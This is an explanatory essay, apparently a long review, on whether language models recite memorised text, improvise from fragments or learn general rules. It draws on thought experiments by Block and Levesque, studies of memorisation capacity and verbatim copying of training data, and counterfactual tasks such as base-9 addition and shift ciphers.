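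The best reply is that these failures may come from missing context. A reader who uses Claude heavily finds that its failures usually come from having too little information about the situation or what the user wants. Claude does better as the reader supplies more background, until it matches or exceeds the reader's own ability. Howard complains that when he needs a new design, models offer one that looks similar to the existing designs he wants to get away from. But a model has only the information he gives it, which may not include what he is trying to avoid or why.

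Researchers could test this by adding background without changing the problem. If the model then succeeds, it already had the skill. They would have to choose the background carefully, because a user who supplies the right context may have done the difficult part. As another reader remarks, finding that context is often a large part of solving a problem.

### What the improvisation view predicts

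Suppose a model plays whist with one rule changed, so that the lowest card wins each trick. A model that could only recite would be unable to follow the game once play began, or would describe ordinary whist. A model that had learned to apply rules would play about as well as in ordinary whist, because the change is easy to state. The improvisation view predicts that the model would explain the new rule correctly and play sensibly for a while, then occasionally award a trick to the highest card in the same confident tone as before.

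On this view, errors should resemble the nearest familiar case, as Howard's unwanted designs do, and should become more common as a task becomes less familiar, even when it is no harder. If Sutskever is right, practice at the low-card game should improve play at that game much more than at other altered games. The rule-learning view predicts that more of the benefit would carry over to those other games, and the recitation view predicts that it would hardly extend beyond the hands the model had practised. Anyone testing these predictions has to say beforehand which games count as unfamiliar, because otherwise any failure can be attributed to unfamiliarity afterwards.

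## The view that models learn the rules that produce the text

An actor can memorise a whole play by sound, but nobody could memorise a reply for every conversation that might come up. The case for the rule-learning view starts from this limit. If a model correctly answers far more questions than it could store answers to, it must be working some of them out. On the rule-learning view, it does this with general procedures learned in training.

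### A script for every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described his machine with a stored reply for every conversation. He was arguing against the idea that anything able to respond sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent. He imagines programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which at least one side makes sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

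The machine would get through an hour of questions, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He adds that somebody who knew only English could do what the machine does by memorising replies in Chinese. That person would be like Okada with a script long enough to include the question about whether he has eaten.

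Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent. The machine's size is a more practical problem for anyone who wants to use it as a picture of a real chatbot.

Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. A list of every possible conversation would then have (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, entries, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, allows only 100 words per conversation and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and still gets 10<sup>400</sup> entries. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing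 Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber calculated how long a test a machine relying on such a list could pass, given the physical limits on storing and moving information. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at a few seconds.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. That is a fair answer for his purpose, but it doesn't help explain chatbots, which run on real computers.

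Some critics of Searle's Chinese room argued that a program small enough to exist could hold a good conversation only if it contained abstract concepts and some capacity to learn and reason, since nothing else would explain its small size. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting, but he is reluctant to conclude that a small program would be conscious if a huge table with the same replies would not be. The rule-learning view does not need that conclusion, because it is about what models can do.

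### A room that adds twenty numbers

The computer scientist Hector Levesque replaces conversation with addition in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), because a sensible conversation is hard to define exactly. He imagines a man who cannot add, alone in a room with a book. People hand him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to hand back the total of each list.

Book A is a table. The man turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and so on until he reaches the answer. There are 10<sup>10</sup> possibilities for each number, so the book needs

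$$(10^{10})^{20}=10^{200}$$

entries. Levesque agrees with Searle that a man who used this book would not be adding, but points out that no such book could exist. A partial copy would be useless. If it held 10<sup>20</sup> answers, the chance that it covered a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10<sup>180</sup>.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet and contains a table of the hundred sums of two single digits, with instructions for working through the columns from right to left. To add 47, 38 and 26, for example, the man would combine 7, 8 and 6 to get 21, write down the 1 and carry the 2. He would then combine 4, 3, 2 and the carried 2 to get 11, for a total of 111. Levesque says that someone who memorised Book B would have learned to add, even if he had never heard of addition and did not know that the symbols were numbers.

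This is an answer to Searle, who said that he could memorise his whole rule book and still understand no Chinese. Levesque argues that anyone who memorised a usable book for the addition room would learn to add, and that Chinese conversation must be even harder to fake. The claim about Chinese is weaker because it relies on a comparison with Book B, which plainly contains addition, whereas nobody has seen the book for Chinese.

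Book C is closer to a language model because it combines a lot of storage with a method. It comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which Levesque thought was about the most anyone could build in 2009. The man uses the device to add each number to a running total, and follows a rule for the carries. Levesque counts this as adding too, since it is column addition with very large "digits". But if people only asked for the sum of two ten-digit numbers, the man could look up each answer in one step, and Levesque would not call that adding. So a correct answer is evidence of a method only when the table of answers would be too big to store.

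### How much a real model can store

With the estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter, the same check is possible for a language model. A model with 70 billion parameters could store

$$70\times10^{9}\times3.6=2.52\times10^{11}\text{ bits}=31.5\text{ gigabytes}.$$

Morris and colleagues put a modern training set of 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes, which is 222 times what the model could store. Their figure looks too low for plain text, because it allows less than half a byte per token. At roughly four characters per token, the text would take up about 60 terabytes, or 1,900 times what the model could store. But 7 terabytes might be about right for the text after very good compression, which is the fairer comparison because a model does not have to store text letter by letter. With either figure, the model has room for less than half of one per cent of its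 training text.

Morris and colleagues measured the 3.6 bits on models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model is 3,500 times larger than the largest of these. They also describe their measurements as a lower bound, since training may not store the data as efficiently as possible. They did train models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but only to test a formula based on the estimate. The formula predicts how well someone could tell whether a passage had been in the training data. Most of its predictions were close, although one was nine points too high on a 100-point scale.

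The rate also varies with the set-up. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to another family of small models and found only about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate the 70-billion-parameter model would hold about 7 gigabytes. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate, though. Developers commonly use 16 bits for each parameter, so the whole model can hold at most 140 gigabytes of information, which is only 2 per cent of 7 terabytes.

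The model also has too little storage to memorise every sum of two ten-digit numbers. All 31.5 gigabytes would hold about 7 billion of the 10<sup>20</sup> answers. *About the Addition Competition*, from the investment firm Paradigm, invites people to train the smallest possible transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to do these sums. An entry must get 99 per cent of 10,000 unseen sums right. The man in the addition room could have done this with a large enough table, but a small network has no room for one, so it must have a method to succeed.

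Models might learn rules because they run out of room to memorise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity. Models trained on still larger datasets memorised less and predicted new text better. The researchers suggest that a model with no room left for separate examples has to store what the examples have in common.

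Song and Ye found that this cannot be the only reason. They trained small networks on division in a kind of clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a prime number. If they wrap around at 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 times 2 is 10, which wraps around to 3. The researchers trained the networks on half of the possible divisions and tested them on the other half. With the prime 113, storing the training answers takes about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at the measured rate. Networks slightly too small to store them still got almost all the unseen divisions right, so they had apparently found something shorter than the list of answers. Somewhat larger networks had enough room for the list but generalised just as quickly, because they took fewer passes through the data to learn the rule than to memorise an equivalent amount of random data. Even larger networks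 memorised the answers first and generalised later.

In *Artificial Addition*, a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, people who do not know how addition works try to build a calculator by storing one sum after another. Some of them hope that real addition will appear in the network once it contains enough facts. Yudkowsky means this hope to sound foolish, but Song and Ye gave their networks only a list of answers, and many of the networks learned to supply answers that were missing from the list.

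Language is less regular than clock arithmetic. Most grammatical rules have exceptions, and facts such as a person's date of birth can't be worked out from a rule, so a model that writes about the world also has to memorise a lot.

### Whether models are "just" pattern matchers

Someone who holds the rule-learning view can accept most of the common criticism that language models are "just" pattern matchers, look-up tables or autocomplete. Models do respond to patterns in their input, and most of what they know comes from text that people wrote. But it doesn't follow that they can only recite or will never cope with anything new, as the word "just" suggests. Book B is also only a set of instructions for matching symbols, and it gives the right total every time.

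"Just predicting the next word" has the same weakness. It describes what developers reward during pre-training, but not how the model makes its predictions. Evolution similarly favoured people who had descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception and study mathematics. Being able to calculate would help a model predict the next line of a calculation, but only experiments can show whether training gives it that ability.

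In an early experiment in 2022, Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google trained PaLM, a Google language model, further on technical writing until it could solve about half of a set of difficult mathematics problems. They then looked for signs of memorisation. They searched the training data for the 100 problems on which the model did best and found none of them. The model did no worse when they changed the wording or the numbers in problems. Its solutions, except for very short ones, did not resemble the official ones. These results are hard to explain by stored answers. However, a stored template with gaps for the numbers would still work if the numbers changed, so the experiment is better evidence against the recitation view than against the improvisation view.

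### Fragments, tricks and wrong rules

The argument from size rules out a complete script, but it doesn't show that a model has learned general rules. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so Block suggested that a machine could match them by combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with "a bag of tricks". He was thinking of the tricks in a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. The program was about 200 lines long and worked mainly by looking for key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

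A mixture like this is more plausible for chatbots than one would expect from the enormous numbers. Stored answers are useless in the addition room because the lists are random, but people repeatedly ask chatbots for the same recipes and spelling rules. A model could easily store good answers to many common questions and put together fragments for the rest, which is roughly the improvisation view. Block admits that tricks only postpone the problem and that a long enough conversation would defeat the machine. A very unusual conversation might defeat it sooner.

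Book C also joins stored fragments, but Levesque still counts it as adding. Its rule for joining them works for every list, whereas Weizenbaum's tricks work only while the user says the right sort of thing. So showing that a model has stored many fragments does not decisively refute the rule-learning view. Critics would have to show that the model's way of joining them is unreliable.

A compact rule can be unreliable too. Suppose a child learns to multiply by ten by writing a zero at the end of the number. The rule works for every whole number without the child memorising any answers, but it turns 2.5 into 2.50. Similarly, Jeremy Howard's curve through the bacteria counts is a short formula that fits all the data and then goes wrong. The argument from size therefore does not refute Howard, who never claimed that models store everything.

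Choi, a recent defender of the rule-learning view, makes a similar distinction. He defines the "intelligence density" of a system as

$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{\log N}{C},$$

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, and C is the length of its full description. An output is independent of another if knowing one is no help in predicting the other. The description of a table gets longer with every answer, so its density falls towards zero as it grows. In Choi's sense, a system knows a subject if N increases without limit while C stays the same. A version of Book B for lists of any length would meet this condition, but Book A would not. Correctness is a separate matter. A system that meets the condition and gives wrong answers is, in his words, "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer".

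Choi would test whether a system knows a subject by giving it a problem too large for stored answers to be plausible, and checking whether each step follows from the last by a short, regular rule. This is a good test for arithmetic, but harder to apply to conversation. Choi thinks current language models pass, because people who question them can recognise such a rule in what they write. He rejects the description of models as stochastic parrots, arguing that their outputs suit the context and are independent of unrelated outputs. But an improvising actor's lines also suit the scene and are hard to predict from other scenes, so this argument does not count against the improvisation view.

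Others defend models by pointing to their results. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that such arguments depend largely on benchmarks, which measure particular abilities under controlled conditions, and that doing well on them does not imply general intelligence. The addition room suggests that some benchmarks are better evidence than others. A model has more than enough capacity to store the answers to a fixed list of a thousand questions, but if it does well on questions drawn at random from 10<sup>20</sup> possibilities, it must have a method, though one that may work only for questions of that kind.

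### What the three views predict

The table shows what each view predicts for five kinds of evidence. Its last column marks where two views predict the same result, since that result can't be used to choose between them. In the table, the recitation view covers only long stored passages, because a version about pieces of a few words would be hard to tell apart from the improvisation view.

| Evidence | Recitation view | Improvisation view | Rule-learning view | Where two views agree |
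|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Much of the output matches training text at length | Few long matches, mostly of often-repeated text | Few long matches, mostly of often-repeated text | Improvisation and rule-learning: little long copying |
| Altered tasks | The usual answer, which is now wrong | Some right answers, with lapses into the usual one | Nearly as good as on the original task | Recitation and improvisation: errors match the usual answer |
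| Unfamiliar languages, with a grammar supplied | Failure | Passable where the language resembles a known one | Correct even where the grammar is unlike any known one | Improvisation and rule-learning: some success with similar languages |
| Internal workings | Stored passages and answers | Many partial patterns, each covering some cases | One procedure that serves many cases | Recitation and improvisation: no general procedure |
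| Distance from training data | Sudden failure once nothing stored fits | Gradual decline, even if tasks get no harder | Little decline unless tasks get harder | Recitation and improvisation: worse results further away |

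## How much of what models write is copied from training data

If models mostly recite, long stretches of their output should match their training data, but such matches should be rare if they improvise or apply learned rules. Researchers can search for matches, but they first have to decide what counts as memorised.

### Two measures of memorisation

Most studies look for verbatim memorisation, in which a model continues a passage from its training data exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the GPT-Neo models, which have up to 6 billion parameters, and found more copying when the model was larger, when the passage appeared more often in the training data, and when the prompt was longer. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages exactly. The largest completed 33 per cent of them after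 a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after a prompt of 450. These figures are high because the researchers deliberately included many passages that were repeated hundreds of times in the training data. They estimated the share for the training data as a whole at 1 per cent or more.

The researchers ruled out better guessing as an explanation for the results by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had learned from a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed only about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent.

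Counterfactual memorisation excludes this kind of success because it is the difference in accuracy on an example between models that saw it in training and models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) estimated it in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* by training 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the same documents, so about 100 models saw any given document and about 300 did not. Accuracy was the share of a document's tokens that a model predicted correctly.

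Suppose models trained on a news story predict 70 per cent of its tokens correctly, and models not trained on it predict 42 per cent. The story's score is the difference, 0.70 − 0.42 = 0.28, which is about what Zhang and colleagues measured for a report on a Texas student's suspension from school. A recipe for pork soup with wonton noodles scored 0.58. Notices about stock options scored only 0.04, because the training data contained many that differed mainly in the company, the date and the prices.

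The two measures can give different results for the same text. A model may recite Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" soliloquy perfectly, but the counterfactual score of any one copy would be close to zero, because a model trained without that copy would still have seen many others. Verbatim memorisation is therefore the better test of whether a model has learned its lines.

Text that appears often may also be simpler, so it is hard to be sure that repetition itself causes memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing how many times, from 0 to 256, to insert each of a set of book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data. More copies led to more memorisation, but the same number of copies had less effect when the training data contained 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. The finished model had not memorised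 text that was inserted only in the first quarter of training.

Training on a single copy of a test question with its answer was enough to raise scores on several tests, but it mostly did not help with unseen questions from the same tests. One test, WinoGrande, asks which of two words makes sense in a sentence. When the researchers presented memorised WinoGrande questions in a new format, the models did worse on them than on questions they had never seen. Some of the models thus behaved like Okada hearing an unexpected cue, as the recitation view predicts. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues suspect that the models saw too few questions to learn the task itself.

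### Whole books in open-weight models

Averages over a whole training set hide large differences between documents. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 200 books one at a time using 14 open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model, given the preceding 50 tokens, had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it exactly.

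That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would have only a $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent, chance of getting all 50 right. When the researchers tried books published after the models' training had ended, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed.

By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, had memorised about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words, it could reproduce nearly the whole book. It had also memorised almost all of *1984*, but less than 0.5 per cent of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* are in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The model had memorised about 0.6 per cent of a random sample of passages from Books3.

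The table shows how much three models had memorised of two books, with the threshold raised to a 1 in 100 chance. All three models trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

So a model can train on a book without memorising much of it. Larger models usually memorise more, but size cannot explain the difference between the two Llama models, which are nearly the same size. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to developers' training choices.

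The most heavily memorised books tend to be popular ones, probably because the web contains so many copies and quotations of them. Apart from this, a book's popularity seems to make little difference. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into training data equally often, their models memorised both about equally well.

With *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B is like an actor who has learned a script. But most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the 200 books, as expected given their limited storage capacity. An actor who knows *Hamlet* by heart can still give someone directions to the station without quoting it. Similarly, a model's ability to recite a famous book does not show that its answer to an ordinary question comes from a stored passage.

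### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Models can reproduce a passage exactly for different reasons. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divide such passages into three kinds:

- **Recitation** covers passages that appear at least six times in the training data, such as Bible verses and software licences.
- **Reconstruction** covers passages with an obvious pattern, such as a rising series of numbers, which a model can continue without having stored them.
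- **Recollection** covers the rest, which are rare in the data and follow no such pattern.

Most of what the Pythia models had memorised was recitation. Recollection rose from 4.5 per cent of the memorised passages in the smallest model to 11.3 per cent in the largest, while the share of reconstruction hardly changed. The line between recollection and reconstruction is rough, because the researchers checked for only two patterns, repetition and counting. Much of the code they classed as recollection follows other templates.

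Hamlet's soliloquy is a clear case of recitation. In 2023 the blogger Bill Benzon gave ChatGPT the speech's first six words and got the whole speech back. When he entered "The insolence of office", a phrase from the middle, ChatGPT returned most of the speech, starting from the beginning. But when he tried "and sweat under a", it replied that the message seemed incomplete. After a hint that the phrase came from Hamlet's famous soliloquy, it named the speech correctly and quoted the opening lines, which do not contain the phrase.

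Benzon reports similar results with the Gettysburg Address in *Notes on ChatGPT's "memory" for strings and for events*. ChatGPT recognised all four phrases from the start of a line. It recognised none of the four that cut across the grammar, such as "fought here have thus", unless Benzon added that they came from a very well-known speech. Benzon compares this to a musician playing a tune by ear, who may have to go back to the beginning after getting lost. By contrast, when Benzon asked twice about the Johnstown flood of 1889, ChatGPT gave two differently worded accounts. These were only a few prompts to one early chatbot, but they suggest that it recited some texts and wrote more freely on other subjects.

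Even an exact match does not prove that the same passage was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues collected passages that a model could complete exactly, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of those passages. Some of these followed simple patterns, and many had near-copies still in the data. When the researchers also removed passages with partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

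The near-copies are more like the stitched-together text that Bender and her co-authors describe than like lines an actor has learned. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, also describes models assembling a memorised passage from several similar passages.

### How much ordinary output is new

Most of these experiments give a model part of a text to see whether it will produce the rest, but users more often ask for a letter or an explanation. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave ordinary requests to versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini and compared the replies with 10 terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, between 7 and 15 per cent of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. About 2.5 per cent of replies contained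 a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000.

Fifty characters is only about nine words, and some of the matches were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Some of the overlap also came from memory, since news articles about events before a model's training ended had almost twice as much overlap as articles about later events. Overlap varied even more with the kind of writing. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged 27 per cent.

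People copied less on the same tasks, and at least half of their texts contained no match of 50 characters. Film reviews were a partial exception. Human reviews had an average overlap of over 7 per cent because some reviewers had plagiarised others. The true figures for models are probably somewhat higher than Aerni and colleagues report, because the web text they searched ended in March 2022 and did not include the developers' private data.

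Other researchers have compared shorter combinations of words in model and human text. In the RAVEN study of 2023, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that text from GPT-2 and three other models was less novel than human text in small details, such as which words depend on each other. Its overall sentence structure was at least as novel, although the models occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words. William Merrill and colleagues found in 2024 that the Pythia models produced more new sequences of up to four tokens than people did, but fewer new longer ones. The two results are hard to reconcile for short combinations, perhaps because the studies measured different things in different models. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) compared ChatGPT with skilled human writers and found that ChatGPT's text matched existing web text more often at every sequence length tested.

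*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compared the output of Pythia models of different sizes with the frequency of related phrases in their training data. Larger models did better on every task. On factual questions, they also relied more on memorisation, but on translation and reasoning, their output became more novel as it improved. This is hard to explain if models improve only by storing and reciting more text.

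Researchers can make these comparisons for Pythia because its training data is public, as it is for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data within seconds. It highlights long or unusual strings in a reply that also appear in the data, and shows the documents they appear in. In a story in the style of Tolkien, for instance, it matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In a correct solution to a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it found that this step also appeared in the post-training data:

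$$\binom{10}{4}=\frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!}=210$$

The match is weak evidence of copying, because any student calculating the number of ways to choose four things from ten might write the same line. OLMoTrace's developers warn against assuming that a matching document caused the output. A long highlight can also be misleading because, according to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the tool joins overlapping matches even when the combined string appears nowhere in the data.

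*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same approach on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found little overlap with the training data. Of the matching text, 86 per cent was in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1 per cent in its final decisions. The second figure may be low partly because a decision presumably takes far fewer words than the reasoning behind it.

Low rates of copying are evidence against the idea that models recite long passages most of the time, but they do not help to choose between the improvisation and rule-learning views. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, points out that exact matches help to trace memorised facts. Such matches do not explain how a model combined what it had learned to produce a translation, a poem or a piece of reasoning.

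### Copied ideas in new words

A search for matching strings may find nothing when a student copies an essay by rewriting it sentence by sentence, and it can miss copied code in the same way. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming variables and other identifiers. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on snippets of more than 15, because each new name interrupts the match. Jeremy Howard could therefore be right that Claude's compiler is mostly LLVM and GCC rewritten in Rust, even if a search found hardly any shared text.

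Models can also store facts without storing the sentences that state them. Wei and colleagues trained some models on several paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. These models could still supply personal details when prompted with new wording. When the prompt contained only a person's name, the larger of these models sometimes did better than a model trained on exact copies.

It is harder to say when an idea counts as copied. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, says that repeating a fact requires no generalisation, imitating a person's style requires some, and writing a new story requires a lot. But it also says that nobody has found a clear line between memorisation and generalisation.

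Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for earlier versions of the ideas in 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. In 12 of them, or 24 per cent, the method matched earlier work step by step or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the original authors confirmed this. The figure rises to 36 per cent including cases in which the original authors did not reply. The worst cases had passed an automatic plagiarism check.

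The experts had limited time, so they may have missed some sources. On the other hand, they were instructed to assume plagiarism and look for it, and experts who did the same with human proposals might find it in many of those too. The results are also not clear evidence of memorisation, because the program that wrote most of the proposals, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, began by retrieving related papers. Claude may have taken some of the ideas from those papers rather than from its training data.

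## Whether skill survives when a familiar task is altered

Changing a task is a more direct way to check whether a model's skill depends on having met that task before than searching for matching text, which cannot settle the question. A director who doubted that Eiji Okada knew French could ask him to play the scene again with every verb in the past tense. A French speaker would manage this with a few slips, but Okada could only repeat the lines he had learned.

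Researchers similarly test models with counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one rule changed. The altered task requires the same skill, but the usual answer is wrong. Researchers compare a model's scores on the two versions. A model that recites memorised answers should do much worse on the altered version, one that has learned general rules should score about the same, and one that does both should lose some accuracy. Milder tests keep the rules and change only the names, numbers or wording.

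The drop in a model's score on altered tasks does not show how much of its original score came from memory. Suppose a model correctly answers 50 of 100 ordinary sums from memory and works out the other 50 by a method that is right 80 per cent of the time, so it gets 90 right. On 100 altered sums it has to use the method every time and gets 80 right. Its score falls by only 10 points, even though half of its ordinary answers came from memory.

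### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these tests in *Reasoning or Reciting?* They altered 11 tasks, including addition, programming, chess and drawing, and tested GPT-4 and three other models on them.

For addition, they changed the base. Ordinary numbers are in base 10, where the digits run from 0 to 9 and the second column from the right counts tens. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column counts nines, so "10" means nine. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, start on the right. 7 plus 2 is nine, so write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 plus 6 plus the carried 1 is nine again, so write another 0 and carry 1. The answer is 100, and converting everything to base 10 confirms it:

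$$27_9+62_9=(2\times 9+7)+(6\times 9+2)=25+56=81=9^2=100_9$$

In base 10 the same digits add up to 89. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a model that gives 89 as the base-9 answer has given the familiar base-10 sum instead.

When asked to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2 per cent of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6 per cent in base 9. To check whether it had simply misunderstood the instruction, Wu and colleagues described the base in the same words and asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for instance, the number after 18 is 20. GPT-4 got 90 per cent of these right, so it had usually understood the change of base but still could not add reliably. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, passed the check less than half the time, so it may have misunderstood the instruction.

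The table gives GPT-4's scores on some of the other tasks, again with step-by-step answers.

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a program does | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
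| Placing objects on a grid | North and south swap | 98.0% | 71.0% |
| Placing objects on a grid | East and west swap | 98.0% | 23.0% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no skill left there, although it could always say where the swapped pieces started. It kept most of its skill on the logic task. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

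Some of GPT-4's mistakes on altered tasks were the correct answers to the familiar versions. In the drawing task, it had to write code for a picture turned upside down or on its side, along with a straight line that served as the check. It turned the line correctly but sometimes left the house or the penguin upright. Both the recitation view and the improvisation view predict mistakes like this.

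GPT-4 also did better when the altered rule was fairly common. It scored 60.2 per cent in base 8 and 74.0 per cent in base 16, both of which programmers use, but 56.5 per cent in base 11. Base 11 is the closest of the three to base 10, so similarity to ordinary arithmetic does not explain these scores. Likewise, some plotting software measures height downwards from the top, which may be why swapping north and south reduced performance less than swapping east and west.

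When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4 per cent, still more than 11 points below its score in base 10. This improvement is also hard to explain as recitation. Sixteen examples cannot supply the answers to a thousand different sums, so they must have helped GPT-4 to apply a method.

Scores on these 11 tasks are hard to find for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The gaps may have closed since the table's results, but it is best to treat them as unmeasured for current models.

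### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher disguises a message by moving every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. STAGE becomes FGNTR with a shift of 13 and UVCIG with a shift of 2. Anyone who can decode one by counting back through the alphabet can decode the other, and the shift of 2 takes less counting. But people on internet forums use the shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so it is about 60 times as common online as the shift of 2.

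McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this difference in *Embers of Autoregression*. They gave GPT-4 the shift and an example, then asked it to decode ordinary English sentences. It got 82 per cent right with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used and many tutorials mention. It got at least half right with a shift of 13, but less than 3 per cent with every other shift, including 2.

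A common shift is easier for a model partly because the training data contains more examples of it. A model that has often seen "gur" next to "the" does not need to count back 13 places for each letter. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested the effect of frequency by adding new tasks to the training data at chosen rates. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, which suggests that they should also have less trouble with unusual shifts.

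The other reason is that language models favour likely sentences. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an answer once the coded message is known:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{message})\propto P(\text{message}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer})$$

For someone who decodes perfectly, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except the correct one, so how ordinary the answer sounds makes no difference. A model that is unsure of some letters still has several possible answers and tends to choose the most ordinary one. With the shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of likely sentences but only 13 per cent of unlikely ones. In one message with a shift of 2, the correct answer was "Well, if they don't come, so be it", but GPT-4 filled the gaps with guesses and wrote "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

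Sorting showed the same effect of frequency. GPT-4 correctly sorted 80 per cent of word lists into alphabetical order, but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. With numbers, it scored 82 per cent in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, two orders that web pages mention about equally often. If reversing an order were hard in itself, GPT-4 should also have done much worse at sorting numbers in descending order.

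McCoy, Yao and colleagues returned to these tests a year later in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). They used o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. For example, it correctly formed a word from the second letters of a list of words 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-4.

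The gap between common and rare versions of a task came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the encoded sentence was an unlikely one, the model decoded a shift of 13 letters better than a shift of 12. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning for the shift of 12 and for acronyms built from second letters than for the common versions, even where it was no less accurate.

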